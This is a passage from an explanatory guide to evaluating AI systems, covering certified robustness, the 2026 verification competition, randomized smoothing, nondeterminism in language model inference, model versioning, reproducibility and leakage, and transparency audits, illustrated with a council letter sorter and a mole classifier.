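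Verification can be slow because each split can double the number of cases, and a network may have millions of neurons. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, and no known method is fast for all such problems. Memory is also a constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one very wide layer can take about 4 gigabytes, not counting the memory the verifier needs for its own calculations.

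### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP compares verifiers each year on the same problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. According to Ladner and colleagues, 13 tools entered in 2026, and the main track had 3,373 problems on networks with about 100 to 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track, compared with 24 sets in 2026.

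The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 92%.

The 94% depends heavily on the mix of problems. Almost a third involve tiny networks that classify sentences, and the winner solved all of these. A deliberately simple tool that the organisers included as a baseline solved 46% of all the problems.

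| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

Difficulty depends on more than a network's size. Some of the VGGNet16 problems are easier because they let the attacker change only one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are hard to verify even when they are small, because they multiply varying quantities together. Images that simple methods could verify were also removed from the transformer problems, which lowers the score further.

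Eight of the 13 tools gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The worst had 955 such errors, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Two others had 94 and 58, the winner had one, and Vibecheck had none.

For assurance, a false proof is much worse than a false counterexample, but the published error counts combine the two. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, whereas a false proof can be detected only if someone finds a real counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the winner reported 123. ACT may be better at these, but the designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so the competition offers almost no way to catch a false proof there. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require tools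 to produce proofs that another program can check.

A correct proof of robustness may not hold when the network runs on a real computer, because verifiers model the network using exact real numbers, whereas computers round. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 can give 0, while (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 gives 1, and different hardware may do the sums in different orders. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but badly on particular computers, and these misled every verifier they tested. Rounding can also cause errors in the verifier's own calculations. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a published certifier that calculated that the output of a network with tiny weights couldn't change at all, when a slight change to the input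 could flip the label. The system under test should therefore include the hardware and number format, and evaluators should report which ones a proof covers.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, took a different route, which treats the network as a sealed box. For the mole program it would work like this:

1. Make many copies of the photograph and add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
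2. Run the program on each copy and take the most common label as the answer. The program plus this vote is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier.
3. From a fresh batch of noisy copies, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that the program gives that label.
4. If p is above 0.5, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share p of a bell curve to lie below it. For p = 0.99, it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

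The formula follows from the worst possible arrangement of failures. If 1% of noisy copies get a different label, the attacker does best when those copies all lie beyond a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations from the photograph. Moving the photograph towards the boundary puts more copies beyond it, but they become the majority only after the photograph has moved the full 2.33 standard deviations. Any other arrangement of the failures needs at least as large a move.

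The lower bound p comes from the same calculation as the council's test of urgent letters. If 299 noisy copies all get the same label, then p is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. The number of copies needed rises quickly with the radius. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 1 requires p to be about 0.99997, which takes roughly 95,000 copies that all get the same label. More noise also extends the radius, but it makes the photographs harder to classify. The guarantee is never quite certain, because p is estimated from random samples.

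Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at a distance of 0.5. Other researchers had already proposed smoothing with looser guarantees. Nobody had yet shown that any other kind of certified defence could work on ImageNet.

A distance of 0.58 is small for a photograph. A typical input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. An attacker could change about 22,000 of them by one step out of 255 and stay within this distance, and nobody would notice. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. Brightening the whole photograph by one percentage point is a change of about 3.9, nearly seven times the certified distance.

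The L2 guarantee also gives little protection against an attacker with an L∞ limit. A conversion in *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) implies that, for a photograph of this size, the guarantee covers changes of only about 0.4 of a step when every value changes at once, whereas RobustBench lets attackers change each value by up to eight steps.

### What a certificate is worth

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security", mainly because a certificate gives a distance to the nearest change of label without showing that the present label is right. If somebody altered a mole photograph before it reached the program, the program could issue a valid certificate for the wrong answer. Certificates can even help an attacker who sees them, since they show where not to search.

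Certificates also cover only the kind of change their formula specifies. Cullen and colleagues give the example of rotation, because turning an image slightly can move it far in L2 distance. A clinic has more reason to worry about a hair across the mole or a different camera, and neither change is likely to stay within an L2 distance of 0.58.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) replies that robustness to small changes of this kind is a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. If a program's answer flips when 22,000 colour values change by one step, it is hard to trust the program to cope with a hair in the image. The paper also argues that certificates end the cycle of defence and attack, because no future attacker can break a correct certificate within its stated limits. This is a serious advantage, given that twenty or more defences have already been broken. Cullen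 and colleagues accept that partial protection is still protection, but expect people who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other precautions.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a certificate's value depends on how well its formula describes the real danger. The formulas for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks in VNN-COMP do this quite well. The networks' five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and engineers can state a property such as "in this range of positions and speeds, never advise this turn". The networks are also small enough that the three best tools settled all 186 problems. For photographs, nobody has a formula for "still looks like the same mole", so certificates use L2 distance, which is a rather poor substitute.

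Certification also reduces accuracy. The networks in VNN-COMP with proofs at 8/255 label about 57% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.7% for the leader on RobustBench. A hospital would have to accept many more errors on ordinary images in return for protection from an attack it may never face.

### Larger models

Recent work has made certification possible for much larger image classifiers. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduces a network whose output can never move farther than its input does. If the sign of a single output score decides between two classes, a score of 0.8 means that no input change smaller than 0.8 can flip the label. Certifying an input therefore takes one run of the network and no random sampling.

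Hu and colleagues' largest network has 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet at an L2 distance of 1, it is provably robust on 22.4% of images, up from 14.2% for an earlier design, and labels 41.0% correctly without attack. At a distance of 36/255, or 0.14, it is provably robust on 41.2%. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier certified 49% at more than three times that distance, but its guarantee is probabilistic and it needs many more runs per image. Certified accuracy kept rising as Hu and colleagues enlarged their network, so the gap may narrow.

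Vorobyov and Ilyushin addressed the memory limit by dividing a verifier's work between two processors. One of their methods halved peak memory but gave much looser bounds on deep networks. Another cut peak memory by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds. This helps with networks somewhat too large for one processor, but language models are far larger, and the number of cases still grows with each split.

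Size is only one reason language models are hard to verify. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that existing formal verification methods can't readily be applied to them, and instead bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. The bound holds for a fixed prompt, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can choose the prompt. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that generate text from images. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) verifies a smaller component, the classifier that screens a language model's traffic for harmful content, by checking whether a whole region of harmful behaviour falls on the correct side of the classifier's threshold.

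Text also has no natural measure of distance. Verifiers usually work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences inside a model, and prove that every point in some region gets the same label. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs may have limited practical meaning for language. For example, the designers of the sentence problems in VNN-COMP generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting embeddings. Most points in such a box may correspond to no sentence, while a rewording that nobody thought of can fall outside it. Such a proof for the letter sorter would not rule out the claims company's phrase, so the council would still need to hire somebody to look for it.

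## Checking that results can be reproduced

Suppose the tester the council hires finds a phrase that makes the sorter label a routine letter as urgent. The supplier tries the same letter the next morning, and the sorter labels it routine. The supplier may have fixed the fault without telling anyone, the tester may have miscopied the letter, or the sorter may give different answers at different times. The council can't tell which until someone tries to reproduce the first result under the same conditions.

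The easiest check is to rerun the same system. Retraining the model from a different random start is harder, and having another team redo the work is usually harder still.

### Why the same letter can get two answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. Even at temperature zero, where it always takes the token with the highest score, the same input often gets different answers because the scores vary slightly from run to run.

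The variation comes from rounding, which can also undermine proofs of robustness. A language model's scores come from very long sums, and rounding makes the results depend on the order of the additions.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that results vary mainly because of changes in the batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, each core of the graphics chip (GPU) can do whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts. The scores for a tenant's letter therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A common earlier explanation was that GPU cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but a GPU that repeats one large multiplication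 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

The lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. Both are true, but each new token depends on the ones before it, so a single difference can change the rest of the text.

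Differences like this can change a test score as well as the wording. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The least stable was a small model that reasons at length before answering. Its accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point, partly because each problem counts for less of the score.

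Long reasoning makes the problem worse because it gives a model more chances to reach a near tie between two tokens. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, and the model produced "have". The variation on the 30 problems disappeared when the team did the arithmetic with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. They advise evaluators either to use 32-bit arithmetic or to average several runs at a temperature above zero and report error bars.

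### What exact repeatability costs

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the GPU programs so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Within a year, two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, offered such modes, and DeepSeek had built the method into its training software for DeepSeek-V4, according to Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes the mode as beta and warns that it may be slower. The mode also works at temperatures above zero if the user fixes the seed, the number that starts the random number generator.

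These modes don't yet work for every model. Qin and colleagues varied how the server processed the same text and compared the scores bit by bit. On the model Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode gave identical scores in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes produced mismatches under every kind of variation. When the server processed the text in pieces of different sizes, the scores from vLLM's mode matched in none of 90 comparisons. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, and a mismatch in the scores doesn't necessarily change the text. Still, a supplier who promises a "deterministic mode" should show that it works with the model being sold. Qin's team also built a program called Vosti and used mathematical proof to check that its scores don't depend on how the server schedules the work. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it is slower than SGLang's mode.

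Making one user's answers repeatable can also slow the system for others. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch of 11 needed an exactly repeatable answer, the output of the whole batch fell by 56%. It suggests that this may be why people mostly use such modes for debugging and verification. Faster methods are appearing, such as *CoRun* (2026), which controls batch sizes instead of rewriting the GPU programs and produced 15% to 324% more output than the earlier approach.

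Even a working mode may keep results the same only when the type of chip stays the same. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the lab's programs still give different results on different types of GPU, and proposes arithmetic that would give the same results on each. A perfect score for claim (c) on the supplier's machines may therefore not hold on the council's. The council also needs to run its test while the server is handling a normal day's traffic, because the sorter's results could vary less on an idle server than they will in use.

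### Models that change under the same name

Most organisations rent a model over the internet, so its owner can change it between two runs. The owner sometimes announces these changes. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the name "chat-latest" moved to a newer model four times between June and November 2026, and recommends other models for products. Models with more specific names can change too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and three days later it fixed a fault that had made both worse at understanding images. It kept their names the same and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations.

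The usual protection is a snapshot, a fixed copy of a model with its own identifier, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company's newer identifiers refer to fixed snapshots even though they contain no date. Anthropic doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set by training) under an existing identifier, but it sometimes changes the software around the model, including safety filters and the code that picks each token, which can slightly alter behaviour.

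Products built on a model can change much more. In early March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in its programming tool Claude Code (Fortune, 2026). Users complained that the tool had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced their complaints to three changes, all resolved by 20 April. The interface that developers use to reach the model directly was unaffected, so anyone who tested only that interface would have missed the problem.

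Customers can sometimes detect unannounced changes to a model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 rented models from ten providers and requested one token in reply, with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, for the reasons above, so the team compared 24-hour averages and flagged only large jumps. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They found none in the 19 OpenAI models. At the prices of the time, a year of hourly checks on one model cost 14 cents, compared with $332 for a version that used 100 test questions.

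The team could not confirm the changes. Two providers declined to give details and two did not reply. A jump may also come from new hardware rather than a new model, though either can change the user's results. The bigger limitation is that only 23% of the rented models that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through one large marketplace returned probabilities. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return them, according to OpenAI's changelog, and it doesn't let users set the temperature either.

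Snapshots also expire. OpenAI will shut down its two remaining dated snapshots of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but its table lists the notice date for GPT-4o as 14 October 2026, three months before the shutdown. If the council expects to need to repeat a result years later, perhaps in a court case, the safest course is to run a model with public weights on its own machines and keep a copy of everything.

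### One model, eight set-ups

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested how much one rented model's answers depend on choices that its users might not think important. The task was close to the council's. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already sorted the same questions. Yorke compared eight set-ups that an organisation might reasonably choose. The first gave the model full descriptions of the topics, a coding rule and six worked examples. The others varied this, for example by leaving out the examples, asking for reasoning before the answer, or stating the historical period or the speaker's party.

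Accuracy, meaning agreement with the human coders, ran from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Someone who saw only these figures would conclude that the choice of set-up hardly matters. Yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels from different set-ups:

| Labels from the eight set-ups | Questions |
|---|---|
| All the same, and matching the human coders | 717 |
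| All the same, but not matching | 191 |
| Different, with some matching | 215 |
| Different, with none matching | 76 |
| Total (one answer was missing) | 1,199 |

Some of this variation would have occurred without any change of set-up. Yorke ran the first set-up five times in one day at temperature zero. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels, so the model would fail claim (c), which allows 1%. Across the five runs, 5.42% of the questions changed label at least once. That figure would probably rise with more runs, so anyone claiming consistency has to state how many runs the claim covers. The seven other set-ups each disagreed with the first on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels, well above the 2.78% for identical runs.

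Leaving out questions with unstable answers can make a system look more accurate than it is. When Yorke kept only the 908 questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the first set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. The remaining questions were easier, and half of the questions about public lands had been excluded. A supplier who reports 79% without mentioning the exclusions is describing a test that doesn't resemble the post the council will receive.

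The set-up also affected a common safeguard, which is to send uncertain answers to a person. Yorke simulated a rule that sends an answer for review when the model's probability for a topic is below 0.99. The rule flagged 36% of answers under the first set-up, 41% under another, and only 0.9% when the model reasoned step by step. The last figure may be partly an artefact, because the software sometimes read the probability before the model had given its final answer. But a council could make the same mistake, and its clerks would then be sent almost no answers to review.

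The broad conclusions were more stable. The same five topics were the most common under every set-up. The top two, government operations and international affairs, changed places under three set-ups but in none of the identical runs. Any of the eight would do for a general picture of what Parliament discussed, but they would be much less suitable for deciding which department answers a particular question.

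Yorke's own study shows how easily a result becomes impossible to repeat. The eight set-ups come from an experiment with 17, run in April 2026. The raw answers were lost when somebody deleted the cloud environment that held them, and the labels and probabilities survived for only eight. The five identical runs took place in September, and Yorke had used a general name for the model instead of a dated snapshot, so some of the difference between the set-ups and the identical runs may come from a change in the model over those five months. Yorke discloses all this and has published the surviving data and code, so others can check the calculations, but they may not be able to run GPT-4o again after January.

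Yorke also examined 37 official documents, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU, to see whether they call for checks like these. Both sets call for organisations to test and monitor AI outputs, and to have people review them where the stakes are high. A guide for public auditors recommends running the same prompt several times, and the EU's AI Act requires consistent performance from high-risk systems, but neither specifies a measure of agreement between runs. The passages Yorke analysed also don't specifically address the rise in accuracy that comes from dropping disputed items. British documents mostly tell public bodies to check their own use of AI, while the EU makes providers responsible for more of the testing.

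This analysis relies on one researcher's judgement. AI tools helped code the documents, and no second person coded them for comparison. The experiment covers only one task and one model, so its exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but any organisation can repeat the method in an afternoon for the cost of a few thousand short requests.

### Training again with a new seed

Rerunning a trained model tests only that model, so testing the method that produced it requires training again. Developers usually start a network with random weights, show it the training examples in random order, and choose at random which examples to hold back for testing. Changing the seed, the number that determines these random choices, therefore produces a somewhat different model.

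In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier and colleagues measured these sources of variation on five deep-learning tasks. How examples were split between the training and test sets generally affected results more than the random initial weights did, although many researchers varied only the weights. The ideal procedure would also repeat the search for good settings with each new seed, which requires a great deal of computation. Varying as many of the other sources as possible came close to the ideal with about a fiftieth of the computation.

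Ignoring this variation makes results look better than they are. Suppose the mole company trains its program ten times, the ten accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, and it reports the highest. That figure will be about 1.5 points above the average through luck alone, and a hospital that follows the published training method will probably get a worse program. If the company sells the highest-scoring model itself, the hospital doesn't need to retrain anything, but it does need a test of that model on new photographs, because the model's accuracy on the photographs used to select it is inflated.

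Later research by D'Amour and colleagues (2022), cited by Yorke, showed that models with equally good test results can behave differently in use. For example, two versions of the mole program might both catch 95% of melanomas but miss them in different patients. Frohnapfel and colleagues (2026), also cited by Yorke, connect such disagreements to the accuracy rules in the AI Act and propose measures that providers could give their customers.

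Few organisations can retrain a large language model, and customers who rent one can't. The council's nearest substitute is to vary the instructions and examples, as Yorke did. This tests the council's own choices but doesn't measure the effect of chance in the original training.

### When another team redoes the work

A second team with the original data and code can find mistakes that the first team would repeat every time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites large projects from this year in the social and behavioural sciences, in which only about a third of reanalyses closely matched the original result and about half of published claims held up with new data. Even in fields that require authors to share data and code, about a quarter of articles contained significant coding errors. It is hard to tell from these figures whether machine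 learning does better or worse.

An exact rerun will not reveal some mistakes because they are part of the data. The most important is data leakage, in which a model gets information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. Suppose the mole company has four photographs of each of 1,000 moles, trains its program on a random 80% of the photographs and tests it on the rest. The chance that a test photograph shows a mole with no pictures in the training set is about 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the program can score well on almost the whole test by recognising moles it has already seen. Another team with the same files and code would get the same excellent score. Someone would find the fault only by reading the code that splits the data or trying the program on new patients.

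The remedy is to put all of a patient's photographs on the same side of the split. Leakage can also be subtler. For example, the Epic sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it drew on what doctors already suspected.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in published research. They counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and by 2024 their running list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. In their case study, complex models had seemed much better than older statistical methods at predicting civil wars, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. Their count can't be used to estimate how common leakage is, since it covers only fields where someone looked for it. Other fields probably have the problem too.

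Conferences have tried to prevent such errors with checklists that ask authors to describe their data, settings and number of runs. Pineau and colleagues (2021) reviewed the first large attempt, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, where about three-quarters of accepted papers came with code, up from less than half the year before. This increase made the research more open, but it doesn't show that more of the results were right, because an author can complete a checklist item on data splits without noticing a leak between them.

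Rerunning published code used to take a researcher days, and AI agents can now do much of it. In CORE-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to get the code running and report particular results. The best agent at the time solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Kapoor, one of the benchmark's designers, declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5, working through Claude Code, scored 95% with some grading errors corrected. The designers had chosen papers whose code was known to work, so the score shows how well agents can rerun code, not how often published results can be reproduced. A hospital could now reasonably ask the mole company for a package that an agent can run overnight. Someone would also have to tell the agent to look for data leakage, because otherwise it would just reproduce the flawed result.

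### A record that makes a rerun possible

Nobody can rerun a test knowing only the score and the model's name. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that reproducibility for hosted models depends on logs, prompts and metadata, because outsiders can't get the model itself. For the letter sorter, a usable record would include a checksum, which is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.

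| Item | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider and exact identifier, or a checksum of the weights | A general name later points to another model |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, amount of reasoning, length limit | The provider changes a default |
| Instructions | Full text, including any examples and tools | A small change alters the labels of many letters |
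| Software and hardware | Versions, type and number of GPUs, number format, batch mode | Rounding differs |
| Test data | The letters with a checksum, the correct labels, every exclusion | Nobody can tell whether difficult letters were dropped |
| Training, if any | Data, how it was split, seeds, number of attempts | Leakage, or the best of many tries |
| Scoring | The code, or the instructions to the people who marked the answers | Two teams count different things as errors |
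| Results | Every raw answer with its date and time, stored in two places | Nobody can recheck the scores once the model is gone |

The last item, the stored answers, takes the least effort and is probably the most valuable, because once a provider retires a model, those answers are the only remaining evidence of what it did. Yorke proposes a similar short record that would also name the person responsible for the assessment and list the properties that nobody tested. No public body has tried this proposal yet.

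### Does exact repeatability matter?

One objection to checking reproducibility is that a system can give the same results every time and still be wrong, like the program that labels every letter as routine. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a deterministic system leaves out correctness. On 191 questions in Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups agreed with one another and disagreed with the human coders. Either side may be right about some of those questions, but the set-ups were versions of one model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between eight independent sources would be.

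Exact repetition is also often unnecessary. If the sorter's miss rate stays below 1% from run to run, which letters it misses matters little to the overall claim. Averaging over several runs gives a good estimate of that rate without special software. Paying for a 60% longer running time to get identical answers would be a poor use of the council's money if the same sum could buy more test letters.

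The objection is weaker when somebody needs to explain why results differ. In the council's test of claim (b), 60 of 1,000 letters changed between right and wrong after the testers added typing errors and rewording. If the sorter's labels varied as often as GPT-4o's did in Yorke's identical runs, about 28 letters would have changed anyway. These chance changes should roughly cancel out in the average, but they widen the interval around it, and they prevent the testers from knowing whether a typing error caused the mistake in any one letter. If the sorter were exactly repeatable, every changed label would come from the altered text. Exact repeatability would also help with the phrase that worked one day and not the next, since engineers can hardly confirm that they have fixed a fault that comes and goes by itself.

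People affected by the sorter have a different complaint. Two tenants who send the same letter on the same day could end up in different queues because the server was busier in the afternoon. There may be few such cases, and human clerks are inconsistent too, but the council would find it hard to defend the result to the tenant who waited. It therefore has a reason to use the repeatable mode for real post, even if it tests without it. If it does, it has to test the sorter in that mode as well, because switching modes changes the system being tested.

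## Checking transparency: documents, records and explanations

A tenant whose urgent letter spent two weeks in the routine queue may ask the council why. The council can look at the supplier's documents about the sorter, its own records of that letter, and any explanation the sorter generated for the label. A document can be incomplete or wrong, a record can be missing, and an explanation can sound sensible but be unrelated to what produced the label. Assessors have to test all three separately because they fail in different ways.

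How much transparency a system needs depends on its use. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, starts by rating this need. It is high for a medical system whose diagnoses nobody can trace, and low for a door lock that recognises faces, because a guard who suspects a mistake can look at the person. The letter sorter would rate at least medium, since clerks have to answer complaints about it. For medium and high ratings, the catalogue covers four risks: that users and affected people can't understand the system, that experts can't, that nobody can audit it, and that it becomes less transparent as it changes.

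The catalogue leaves the numerical targets to the organisation, and most of its requirements on transparency ask for documentation. Only some ask for tests.

### Documents

A model card is a short statement of a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A data sheet describes where a data set came from and how its makers processed it. A system card, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models, is usually much longer and also covers safeguards and safety tests.

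An auditor first scores these documents for completeness against a fixed list. The list has to come from outside the documents, because readers of a well-written document rarely notice what it omits. A possible starting point is ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, which defines items of information about AI systems and relates them to the aims of different stakeholders (ISO, 2025). According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 12792*, a summary on a software-quality site, the standard helps teams decide which information about the model, data, governance and use should go to which group. It is also a European standard, although that alone doesn't make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Because it is a taxonomy and doesn't set a pass mark, the hospital buying the mole program would still have to decide which items to require.

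The auditor then checks whether the statements are true. Suppose the mole program's model card contains 60 checkable statements, such as "the training photographs came from 11 clinics" and "the program rejects blurred photographs". The auditor can check the first against the company's data inventory and the second by giving the program blurred photographs. If six of the 60 statements are false, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them about 92% of the time. If only one is false, the sample will miss it two times in three, so the auditor should also check every statement that the hospital's decision depends on, such as the melanoma detection rate.

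### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known completeness score, rates 13 companies behind large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model (such as data, computing power and labour), 30 the model itself, and 36 its use and effects. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. They settled the rest by discussion, then let the companies respond, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

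IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Midjourney and xAI scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

| Edition | Companies | Who prepared the reports | Average score | Highest score |
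|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the team for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The fall from 58 to 41 doesn't measure how much less companies now disclose, because only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team deliberately made some of the others stricter. The reports that the team prepared also scored about half as much as those from companies, partly because companies can reveal things that outsiders can't find. Still, the index is good evidence that several companies now disclose less. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named its computing provider. Neither gave the equivalent information in 2025.

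The most serious objection is that the index measures whether companies disclose information, not whether that information is true. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, argued that the first edition measured how well companies had documented a commercial product, and that a company could raise its score by hiring people to write documents. It pointed out that GPT-4 scored 48 although OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it built the model. Releasing the weights and training data, which would let outsiders check many of a developer's claims, was worth only three points. Some of these critics had a stake in the matter because they had worked on a model they thought the index had marked unfairly. But Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, also objected that outsiders can't verify most transparency claims about closed models. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model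 Transparency Index* explains that a company earns the point for disclosing a practice even if the practice is bad.

The 2025 edition partly addresses this by requiring published code and prompts before it counts an evaluation as reproducible. However, Wan and colleagues report that almost all of IBM's disclosures follow the format of the example answers they had supplied. This shows that a company can tailor its disclosures to the scoring criteria, though it doesn't suggest that IBM's statements are false. Buyers can use a low score to identify what to ask about, but they still have to check the statements of a company that scores well.

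AI agents can now do some of the searching. For the six companies whose reports the team prepared, an agent found information people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, while people found information the agent had missed on eight. The agent also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant, so experts had to review its findings.

### Records

Claim (d) is that an outside reviewer can trace every decision the sorter makes. Poretschkin and colleagues ask for most of the records the reviewer would need, including stored inputs, outputs, model versions and software versions. But they don't specify a test in which someone picks past decisions and tries to reconstruct them. Without that test, a fault in the logs may go unnoticed until the first complaint.

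The reviewer has to draw the sample from the post room's register and the email server, not from the sorter's own log, because a letter that the sorter failed to log can't turn up in a sample from that log. For each letter, the reviewer then:

1. uses its reference number to look up the version, text, label and any correction by a clerk, without help from the supplier;
2. compares the stored text with the original letter;
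3. runs the stored text through the stored version and compares the labels;
4. checks which team answered the letter and when.

The last step is necessary because an empty correction field could mean that no clerk changed the label, or that a clerk moved the letter by hand without recording it. If the housing emergency team answered a letter labelled routine, somebody must have moved it.

Some labels will differ in the third step even if the logs are perfect. If the sorter varied between runs as much as GPT-4o did in Yorke's experiment, about eight of 299 letters would get a different label. A much larger number would be a sign that the log contains the wrong text or the wrong version.

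Suppose the reviewer can fully trace 293 of 299 letters. Claim (d) fails, because a single untraceable letter refutes a claim about "every" decision. The six failures are 2% of the sample, which suggests that about 400 of the 20,000 letters sent each month are untraceable. If the reviewer had traced all 299, the council could have said with 95% confidence that at most 1% are untraceable, but no sample can prove that none are. A computer can supplement the sample by searching the whole year's records for empty fields, although this won't show whether the completed fields are correct.

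A purely random sample can miss a short failure. If the logs failed for one working day in 250, a sample of 299 letters from the whole year would have about a 30% chance of including none from that day. The reviewer can avoid this by taking at least one letter from each day. Letters from the days around software updates are also worth adding, because version records are most likely to be wrong then.

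The stored letters contain details of people's debts and illnesses, so the council can't keep them forever. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that audit records can conflict with data protection. Claim (d) should therefore state how long the council keeps its records, and the reviewer should include some letters close to that age.

### Does the explanation match the model?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. People can't judge faithfulness just by reading the explanation, because an unfaithful explanation may be more convincing than a faithful one.

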